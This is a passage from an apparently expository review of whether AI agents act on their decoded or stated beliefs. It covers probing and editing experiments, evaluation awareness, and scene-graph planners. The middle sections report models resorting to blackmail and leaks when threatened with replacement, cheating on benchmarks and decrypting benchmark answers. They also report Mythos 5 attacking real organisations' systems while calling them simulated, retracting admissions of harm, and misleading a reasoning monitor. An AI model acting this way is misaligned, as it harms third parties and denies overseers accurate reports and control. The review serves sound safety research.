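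This is a good way to control a robot but weak evidence that the robot acts on an internal picture. The edit comes just before the movement, and the researchers chose it for its effect on the movement. A closer equivalent of the Othello experiment would shift the mug's decoded position five centimetres to the side and check whether the gripper's reach shifted to match.

### The belief-action gap

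Okcu and colleagues combined decoded beliefs, reported beliefs, edited text and edited activations in one study of a language agent. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a nine-by-nine grid with 39 cells it could enter. At each step, it received a text map and was told whether it held the key. It then reasoned in writing and chose to move left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions. For comparison, the researchers also had the agent choose from the map alone, before it had written anything.

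Three probes read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The researchers multiplied the probes' probabilities to get a decoded belief, which assigns a probability to each of the 142 possible states. They also needed to know what the agent wanted, so they assumed that it usually moves towards states it values more and calculated the values that best explained its moves.

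Let V(a) be the average value of the states that action a would lead to, weighted by the decoded belief. The belief-action gap is

R = maxₐ V(a) − V(chosen action)

In an example the researchers invented, moving right has an average value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95. An agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48, which is the value it gave up according to its own beliefs. If it could learn its exact state before moving, it could expect 5.34. The difference of 1.39 between 5.34 and 3.95 comes from its uncertainty rather than from a poor choice.

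The first three rows of this table cover all decisions, and the others show the probes' accuracy on states they had not been trained on:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Key status read correctly | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Door status read correctly | 100.0% | 88.6% |
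| Exact position read correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position read correctly to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. However, the gap could have shrunk partly because the beliefs were less precise. If a belief were spread evenly over the whole grid, all four moves would have similar average values, and the gap would be close to zero whatever the agent did. Less precise beliefs do not automatically shrink the total, which fell by only 15 per cent, and by 4 per cent on states that were new to the probes.

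The values are also uncertain. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of the agent's new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, with four moves to choose from. In a related experiment with four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4 per cent of the agent's moves. When the researchers trained it on the best moves instead, it predicted 96.0 per cent of them, so the activations contained enough information to find a good route. But the route may have come from the fitted values, with the activations supplying little more than the agent's position. Control tasks are meant to detect this problem.

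The agent's reported beliefs changed very little. Its answers about its surroundings were 82.8 per cent correct before it settled on a move and 83.0 per cent correct afterwards. It changed its preferred move 682 times in this part of the study, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its six answers becoming right or wrong. Most of the changes therefore had some cause other than a corrected fact, at least among the facts the researchers asked about.

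### Words changed the move more than activations did

The researchers next gave the agent one map together with reasoning it had written for another map, where it had chosen a different move. On average, the agent gave the move from that reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally chosen for the map it was given a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

A single sentence could have the same effect. At various points in the agent's reasoning, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the agent seemed to recheck the grid and declare its second choice the right move. This sentence redirected the agent every time when it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the agent's preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases. The effective sentence named a move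 but did not describe the grid, so the experiment shows that the agent follows a stated decision, as Mouseli and Moayedi's agents did. It does not show that the agent follows a stated picture of its situation.

Editing the activations was much less effective. The researchers targeted the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could read how decided the agent was:

| Change to the activations | Agent switched to the intended move |
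|---|---|
| Steer towards the move | 3.6% |
| Steer in a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part with activations from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all the activations in the 12-token window | 20.8% |

This does not show that the agent ignores its internal picture. The probe at this point measured how decided the agent was, not what it believed about the grid or which way it wanted to go. The researchers also had no steering direction already known to work on this model, so they could not check whether the method could work. They conclude only that these particular edits gave little control.

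### What failed and successful edits can prove

An edit can fail because the model has another copy of the same information. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer could restore the original colour from activations that the edit had not reached. They got their best results by repeating the edit at several layers. In the grid world, the agent typically wrote about 1,480 tokens of reasoning, and the edit covered only the last 12, so the agent could still use the rest. An edit can also fail because it uses the wrong direction, which might have happened with a linear edit based on black and white discs. Finally, an edit can have no effect because the fact it changes doesn't matter to the next action, even if the agent relies on that fact elsewhere.

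A successful edit can also be misleading, because large changes to activations may simply damage the network. When Okcu and colleagues switched off one component at a time, the agent's move changed in up to 29.2 per cent of cases, even though this edit was not aimed at any move. Researchers should therefore count only changes to the intended action and compare them with the effect of a random edit of the same size. Replacing the whole window changed the move in 25.0 per cent of cases, mostly to the intended one, so it passes the first check reasonably well.

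An edit may also work through a route that the model doesn't normally need. In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often represents the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It must then be finding those moves without the complete board, perhaps by a simpler rule that works when few squares are empty. Yet editing its representation of the board in late games still changed the moves, leaving only 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the model still uses the board late in the game. Alternatively, the board representation may control the moves when someone edits it but contribute little in an ordinary late game.

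The best evidence would combine several checks. Editing a fact in the agent's internal representation should change the action as the researcher predicted from the new fact, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged and have a larger effect than a random edit. Removing the fact from the representation in ordinary runs should also make the action worse. Othello-GPT meets most of these conditions, while the robot and grid-world experiments meet few.

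### Decisions that settle before the text ends

Probes can also show when a model reaches its decision, and so how much of its apparent deliberation came too late to matter.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in two large reasoning models as they answered multiple-choice questions. They stopped the text at many points and predicted the final answer by applying a probe to the activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by having a separate language model judge whether the text so far had revealed an answer. A linear probe on a single token performed near chance, so they used a probe that combines activations from all the tokens up to that point.

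On easier questions that mostly require recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 cases, DeepSeek-R1's probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout. In one of these cases, the model wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all the options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text-reading model's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. The difference would be zero if the probe stayed ahead by a constant amount, so the second figure doesn't mean that the text revealed everything the activations did. Still, the model seems to have needed its written reasoning much more for the harder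 questions.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence after which a model's answer stops changing. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer and recorded that answer's probability. In most cases, one sentence raised the probability much more than any other. Depending on the question set, this sentence came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the reasoning for gemma-4-26B, and 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b.

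To test whether the remaining text mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. Changing 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary preserved the answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent for the same change after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. They describe the later text as having little to no effect, but changing half its numbers changed the answer in 28 per cent of runs. The comparison also somewhat favours their conclusion, because the model still had its intact early reasoning when they corrupted the later text, but had no intact later text when they corrupted the early part.

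Forcing a model to answer is itself an intervention, because the model might otherwise have kept deliberating. Scalena and colleagues also did not test agents, which make many decisions and may never reach a single final answer.

Okcu and colleagues did test an agent, and its decisions settled more gradually. It changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 cases where the agent also stated a decision in its text, its preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. A monitor that waited for the statement would therefore detect the decision late.

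Most of the agent's description of the grid still came early enough to influence its choice. Before the preferred move settled, 68 per cent of the agent's sentences were about reading the map, compared with 29 per cent afterwards. Even after the move settled, the inserted sentence could redirect an agent that was at least 95 per cent sure of its move.

Most driving models write short texts, which leave less opportunity for a decision to become fixed partway through. A researcher could instead train a probe to predict the manoeuvre from the model's activations before the first word. If that prediction were as accurate as one made after the last word, the text probably added little to the decision in those scenes. If someone replaced the text with a false sentence, the model might still follow it, as Alpamayo-1.5 did.

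## Language agents that say they are being tested

Agents that work with software often describe their circumstances, including whether they think a task is real or a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". This ability matters because developers judge a model's safety largely by testing it. If an agent behaves well only when it thinks it is in a test, its test results won't predict what it does for customers.

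An agent that believes it is being tested may think that someone is watching and will judge what it does, which is a reason to behave well. It may also think that the people and computers in the task are not real, so nothing it does can hurt anyone, and it could take that as permission to behave badly. These two interpretations probably explain why some studies link the belief to better behaviour and others to worse.

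### What Claude did when it said the scenario was real

In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave models from several companies harmless business goals in simulated jobs. It then threatened to replace the models or changed the company's direction to conflict with those goals. Models from every developer sometimes responded with blackmail or leaks. In one experiment, Claude had to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, reports that Claude Opus 4 misbehaved 55 per cent of the time when it said the deployment was real and 6.5 per cent of the time when it said it was being evaluated.

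Claude gave its assessment before it acted, so the assessment could have influenced the action. But Claude chose its own assessment, and whatever led it to say "test" may also have made it behave. Suppose that Claude reads the scenario carefully in half of the runs, where it says "test" 95 per cent of the time and misbehaves 4 per cent of the time. In the other half, it concentrates on its goal, says "real" 95 per cent of the time and misbehaves 58 per cent of the time. Even if the assessment had no effect on the action in either half, Claude would misbehave in 55 per cent of the runs where it said "real" and 7 per cent of those where it said "test".

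### Adding the belief to the text

Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the belief themselves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments that did this by editing the model's reasoning. Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2025) found that inserting or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. The two results may not conflict, because the models and outcomes differed. Inserted text can also affect a model differently from text it would have written itself.

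Other researchers put the belief in the prompt. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when observed. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

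Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured changed their success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This suggests that what an agent believes a test is for matters more than whether it believes it is being tested. However, the description also told the agents what counted as success, so it may have changed their goal as well as their picture of the situation.

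*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. This is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, which it at first seems to contradict, because the line is a strong hint about the objective. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

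Both prompt experiments measure only a total effect, which may have bypassed anything the agents wrote about their situation.

### Changing the belief inside the model

Steering can test a belief that the model never puts into words. It worked in at least one case where researchers already knew that behaviour depended on the belief. Hua and colleagues, whose work Donnelly and colleagues describe, trained a model to add a particular type of annotation to its code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering the model's activations towards "deployment" made the annotations less common. In models without such training, Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that steering changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

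Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal signal with what models say. They computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations over 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models they studied, this direction distinguished test questions from real users' messages fairly well at the best layer. A random direction, used as a control, did not separate the two in this way.

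The same direction barely predicted which answers would mention a test. For four of the six models, it correlated with the models' statements more weakly than the best random direction did. This may be partly because the models rarely mentioned testing. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of it, which left little variation to predict. All the prompts in this comparison also came from one honesty benchmark.

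Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models by pushing their activations towards "evaluation", which raised the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model says about being tested, although it hardly predicts such statements in normal use. The scores measure only statements, so they don't show whether the model's other behaviour changed. Under strong steering, one of the four models sometimes returned empty answers.

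### Awareness that models do not mention

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often but mention them less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two versions of Claude. Donnelly and colleagues report the results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

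Someone who counted only spontaneous mentions would conclude that awareness had fallen. But the second row doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 believed during the task that it was being tested, because the question may have made it consider the possibility for the first time.

Anthropic also looks for unstated awareness of being tested in its models' activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, discusses the results in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of test awareness seemed connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per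 cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

The post objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a judge who connects an internal sign to a choice is interpreting a transcript, and the model might have made the same choice without the awareness. The score also doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

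It is also unclear how well these tools detect unstated awareness. To test this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning but to keep adding the symbol. They used the symbol as a label for each answer to check ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool for reading activations, none of which recovered the label reliably.

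The symbol is an imperfect label for agents. The model added it to 99.7 per cent of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 0.2 per cent in scenarios from the agentic misalignment research. Even when told in the prompt that these scenarios were an evaluation, the model added it to only 0.4 per cent. The symbol may therefore mark exam-like questions more than a general belief about being tested. The researchers also built the tools on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the model represents evaluations. The results give good reason to doubt any single reading of unstated awareness, but they don't show that such readings fail in agents.

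AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, warns more broadly that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### When agents took the real internet for a simulation

Sometimes an action makes sense only if the agent holds a certain belief. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the benchmark's answers. It would have had no reason to do this if it had thought an ordinary user was asking, so its belief that it was being tested very probably guided the action.

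A series of real incidents in 2026 is harder to interpret. They happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve secret data. According to their prompts, the Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into systems belonging to real organisations. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, the company thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, since Claude had regularly written in its reasoning that they were.

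In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. By then, its researchers had replayed the transcripts from chosen points with edited evidence or reasoning. They did this for three models:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
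| Mythos 5 | Added an outright statement that the host was real | The planned attack fell to 0% |
| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with an invented one | Backing off fell from 5.5% to 0% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with "real", neutral or "simulated" text | It backed off in 100%, 14% and 0% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a real, long-established business | Engagement with the target went from 69% to 67% |
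| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engagement fell to 23%, nearly all of it read-only |

### Did the belief drive the attacks or excuse them?

When given added signs that the situation was real, Mythos 5 wrote in about 88 per cent of replays that the target might be real, up from 11 per cent, but it went ahead as often as before. If its belief in a simulation had been its main reason for acting, weakening that belief should have made it act less often, so the result suggests that the belief was partly an excuse.

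But an agent that stops only when it is certain that the target is real would give the same results. Mythos 5 abandoned the planned attack when a line in its data stated that the host was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its actions therefore depended to some extent on whether it could still regard the target as simulated. Acting despite a serious chance of harming real people is reckless, but it isn't the same as ignoring its belief about the target.

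A separate incident makes this more generous reading less convincing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The question may have prompted a judgement the model had not made while working, but if it could answer correctly when asked, uncertainty about the facts can't fully explain the attacks.

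The internal research model's behaviour depended much more on its stated picture than that of Mouseli and Moayedi's agents, which had mostly followed their written plan after someone changed the facts in their reasoning. Here, the researchers put the claim about reality first and let the model continue reasoning from it, so the claim could affect the plan. The model went from never backing off to always backing off. Inserting neutral text as a control made only a small difference.

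Opus 4.7's belief about whether the target was real had almost no effect on its actions. When the researchers interrupted it with questions, it said that the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time. It stopped only when it was given evidence against the authorisation. Its belief that it was authorised was poorly founded, and it always gave this belief up when the researchers asked who had granted permission, but the belief still seems to have determined whether it continued the attack. If the researchers had tested only the belief about reality, they might have concluded that the model's beliefs about its situation did not affect its actions.

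### How the goal may have shaped the belief

A belief can drive an agent's actions even if the agent adopted it as an excuse to carry on. Anthropic looked for this by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without its context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1 per cent of its actions. For the internal research model, while it was deliberating about whether the system was real, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent.

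This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The original models' prompt stated that they had no internet access, a legitimate reason to doubt signs of a real connection. The copies did not have that context, and the researchers asked them directly whether each piece was real or simulated, whereas Mythos 5 often did not address the question.

The timing of Mythos 5's statements is stronger evidence. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could affect real systems. It acknowledged that they could in up to about 88 per cent of answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but in only about 15 per cent after 250 actions. The evidence that the internet was real had not weakened in the meantime. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise,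 so its statements depended partly on the audience.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7 per cent. An instruction to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when the instruction was the latest message, but only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going also contributed to the biased reading of the evidence.

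The activations provide weaker support. A tool that translates activations into sentences detected a sign that "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had referred to a simulation. The tool's output can be made up, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. Most likely, the drive to finish the task made the models favour the simulation explanation, which then made it easier for them to continue. Mythos 5 seems to have needed that explanation less than the internal research model did.

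One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. With access to the reasoning, the monitor wrongly treated the targets as simulated because the model had described them that way.

### Why newer models behave better

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

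XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 decided the environment was fake more often than the two newer models did, and was also more likely to cause severe harm once it had decided this. This result favours the training explanation, but it relies on what the models said. A model that behaved well because it recognised the test, but didn't mention it, would produce the same figures.

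Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that nothing was real. This is sensible because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems.

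## Agents built to act through a scene graph or other explicit state

When the language agents attacked real systems, they had the evidence, their goal and their own remarks about a simulation, so they did not have to act on the remarks. A designer who wants an agent's stated picture of its situation to affect its actions can build a planner that receives only that picture. Scene graphs suit this because they are compact and easy to edit.

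Agents with scene graphs follow one of three designs:

- **Graph only:** the planner receives the instruction and the graph, and nothing else.
- **Graph and observations:** the planner also receives camera images or a history of the task.
- **Graph as a side output:** the planner works from the images, and the graph is there for people or other programs to read.

In each case the graph is the agent's own. (The causal scene graphs in CausalDriveBench came from the testers, and the driving models never received them.)

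### Moving a cup from the cupboard to the table

Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring a cup. The cup is in a cupboard with glass doors, and the robot's graph contains the edge in(cup, cupboard). The robot plans to go to the cupboard, open it, take the cup and bring it back. An experimenter now replaces the edge with on(cup, table), leaves the real cup where it is, and has the robot plan again.

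| Design | Expected plan after the edit | What a plan to open the cupboard would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | Go to the table and take the cup | The location reached the planner some other way |
| Graph and observations | Either place | The images outweighed the graph |
| Graph as a side output | Open the cupboard, as before | The planner never received the graph |

The graph-only robot should go to the table and find nothing there. This failure is good evidence that the graph controls the plan. If the robot still heads for the cupboard, the instruction may have mentioned the cupboard, or the planner may have kept its earlier plan. A language model might also guess, because cups are usually in cupboards. The experimenter could rule out guessing by starting with the cup somewhere unlikely, such as the bath.

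If the robot also receives images and still plans to open the cupboard after its graph is edited, the plan bypassed the graph. This doesn't show that the robot always ignores its graph, because the graph might still determine the plan if wooden doors hid the cupboard's contents. One unchanged plan also can't show whether the graph is only a side output that the planner never uses, but reading the system's code would.

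The experimenter has to change every edge that implies the old location, such as contains(cupboard, cup), for the same reason Kang and colleagues had to change both mentions of a number. The comparison should also use the plan made before the robot moves, because once the robot reaches the table, it may build a new graph from new images and restore the original edge.

### What the graph has to contain

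A graph-only planner can work only if the graph includes everything the task requires. Sakçak and Verdoja (2026), in *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning*, set out two conditions for this. Let x be the full state of the world, κ(x) the smaller graph that represents it, and f(x, u) the state that follows when the robot takes action u. The first condition is that, for any two states x and s and any action u,

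if κ(x) = κ(s), then κ(f(x, u)) = κ(f(s, u))

If two situations have the same graph, the same action must lead to the same new graph. A graph that records whether the cupboard is open, but not whether it is locked, fails this condition. A locked cupboard and a closed but unlocked one have the same graph, but only the unlocked one opens when the robot tries the door.

The second condition is that the sequence of graphs and actions must determine whether the robot has completed the task. If someone asks for a clean cup and the graph doesn't record cleanliness, fetching a dirty cup produces the same sequence as fetching a clean one. The graph can leave out the cupboard's colour, because colour affects neither what the robot's actions do nor whether the task succeeds.

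Sakçak and Verdoja prove that if both conditions hold, any plan that succeeds in the smaller graph also succeeds in the full model. The first condition ensures that the plan produces the predicted sequence of graphs, and the second ensures that this sequence is enough to determine whether the task is complete. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the graph correctly represents the state, so it doesn't cover cases where a robot drops the cup or mistakes a bowl for a cup.

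When the graph lacks facts the planner needs, the planner practically has to bypass it and get them from another source, which is probably why many designers let the planner keep the images. Even if the graph contains everything the planner needs, the planner can still bypass it.

### Three scene-graph planners

Ju, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *MomaGraph*, trained a vision-language model called MomaGraph-R1 to write a graph of the objects that matter for a household task, then plan from it. The edges describe positions, such as "in front of", and functions, such as a switch controlling a light. The researchers tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about planning, with and without writing a graph first. All ten scored higher overall with a graph, by between 0.5 and 6.5 percentage points:

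| Model | Without a graph | With a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base of MomaGraph-R1 | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| MomaGraph-R1 | 65.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 71.6% |

These gains don't show that the plans depend on what the graphs contain, though Ju and colleagues treat them as support for planning from a graph. Training raised the model's score by 7.9 points even when it wrote no graph, more than the 6.5 points it gained from writing one. A version trained only on positions scored 59.9 per cent with its graph, lower than the full version without one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the trained weights, as with the driving models that improved after training on explanations.

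MomaGraph-R1 writes both the graph and the plan, apparently with the images still available. In one example, its graph for opening a cabinet lists two handles, both in front of the cabinet and close to it, and gives the action as "pull". The plan calls for pulling one handle to the right and the other to the left. The graph doesn't include these directions, so they must have come from the images or a guess.

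The graph also names the type of action, so editing all of it would change part of the decision along with the description. Ju and colleagues did not edit any graphs, but they ran ten trials of a longer task on a real robot. Eight graphs were correct, and seven of these led to correct plans. The overall success rate was 70 per cent, so the robot apparently failed both times its graph was wrong. That would be expected if the plan depended on the graph, but a single cause, like the fog in the crosswalk example, could have made both the graph and the plan wrong.

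*Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes SG-CoT, a system that comes closer to the graph-only design. A vision-language model turns an image of a tabletop into a graph. A language model then receives the instruction, a list of objects and the kinds of attribute and relation in the graph, but it must query the graph for the facts themselves. When a user asks for "the block inside the red bowl", the language model looks up the red bowls, finds two, looks up what is in each, and asks which block the user meant.

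Removing the edges reduced the success rate from 78 to 44 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 66 to 43 per cent with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. The planner could not fully make up for the missing relations, which is better evidence that it used them than a gain from adding a graph would be. But the success rates were even lower, at 39 and 28 per cent, when the planner received the complete graph at once and could not make queries. A drop in success can therefore result from how the planner receives the facts as well as from which facts are missing.

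Rana and colleagues did not test false edges like the one in the cup example. Their paper is also unclear about whether the planner receives only the graph. The algorithm gives the language model no image, but in one sentence about the experiments they write that the model received "the current observation".

In *Dive into the Scene*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed their system, SceneDiver, to give images priority over the graph. SceneDiver uses the graph to choose which parts of an image to examine, zooms in to check them, then dims and blurs the rest. A vision-language model makes the final decision from the altered image, so the graph affects the decision mostly by determining which parts stay sharp.

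As a stress test, Xiao and colleagues deleted 10 to 50 per cent of the graph's nodes in 500 room-navigation scenes. SceneDiver recovered 96.8 to 98.0 per cent of the missing objects by examining the image again. The researchers measured recovered objects, not changed actions, but the result suggests that a supervisor would gain little control by editing this graph, because the system would probably restore an object that someone had deleted to make the robot ignore it.

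They also trained a small add-on that gives OpenVLA-OFT, the robot model in the mug experiment, a similar ability to focus. It raised success rates by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points across twenty combinations of tasks and disturbances. The robot produces no graph when it runs, so the benefit of scene graphs in this case came entirely from training.

### Beliefs in place of a history

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an agent for text games that involve exploring rooms, finding objects and cooking meals. One language model maintains a list of beliefs, such as where each exit leads, and gives each belief one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model, the policy, chooses the actions. It receives the goal, the beliefs and the latest observation, but no earlier ones.

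The policy can therefore use anything in the latest observation without relying on the beliefs, but specific facts from earlier in the game can reach it only through them. This would allow a clean editing test. If the agent found a key in the library ten steps ago and is now in the kitchen, an experimenter could change the belief about the key's location to the bedroom. Nothing in the kitchen would contradict this, so an agent that uses its beliefs should go to the bedroom. The belief model's instructions also forbid it to write plans or intentions, so the edit would change only the description, whereas in most of the earlier editing experiments the agent could simply follow a written decision.

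Singh and colleagues do not report such a test. In their results, the agent completed an average of 79.3 per cent of games when built on Qwen3-4B, compared with 74.0 per cent for an agent that received the full history. It did worse than the full-history agent on the cooking games (69.0 against 75.5 per cent). When they allowed only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", its average fell to 65.3 per cent. This suggests that the finer labels help, but they trained each version separately, so the comparison doesn't show how one policy would respond to a changed belief.

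### Editing checklists and code traces

*Breaking the Chain* tests how twelve language models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, respond when someone changes an explicit structure. In each of its four tasks, the structure fully determines the correct decision. For example, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking checklist items as true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In one case, a model marked seven items as true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false and had the model continue from the edited checklist, it gave a grade of 6.

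The table averages the published rates over the twelve models:

| Task and structure | Decision matches the model's own structure | Decision matches the edited structure | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers with a checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims with yes-or-no questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table with a query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
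| Predicting what code returns with a step-by-step trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The paper emphasises the gap between the first and last columns, but calculation errors would also produce a gap. A model that always used its checklist but miscounted a fifth of the time would match 80 per cent of the time before the edit, but only about 64 per cent both before and after it. The drop from the first column to the second is better evidence of a bypass, and it is clear for claims and code.

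The code task shows how a model can bypass its trace. Suppose a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the answer is 8. If the researchers change the trace to y = 7, a model that uses it should answer 14, while a model that works directly from the code will still answer 8. The answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own traces 74 per cent of the time but the edited ones only 17 per cent. The smallest model's answers matched each 26 per cent of the time. The large model can probably run the code without the trace. A programmer would prefer its answer of 8, which counts as a failure only because the study tests whether an edit can control the decision.

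Most models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The corrections probably came from harder cases, because the researchers could make them only where a model had got the structure wrong. If the difference isn't explained by harder cases, it would be a problem for supervisors, who mostly want to correct mistakes.

Stronger instructions had mixed effects. Telling models to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" raised the rate at which both decisions matched on claims from 50 to 76 per cent for Qwen-3 32B and from 59 to 75 per cent for Llama-3.1 70B. These are large gains, although the paper describes the overall effect of prompting as limited. The same instruction reduced Qwen3-235B's rate on claims from 10 to 1 per cent and made little difference on code.

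The most reliable remedy was to let a program make the decision, so that the model only had to copy its structure into a request. The gap between the first and last columns then usually fell below three percentage points. The paper takes this as evidence that models had struggled with the calculation in most tasks but had bypassed the trace in the code task. The program removes both problems, so we can't tell from the improvement which one was responsible.

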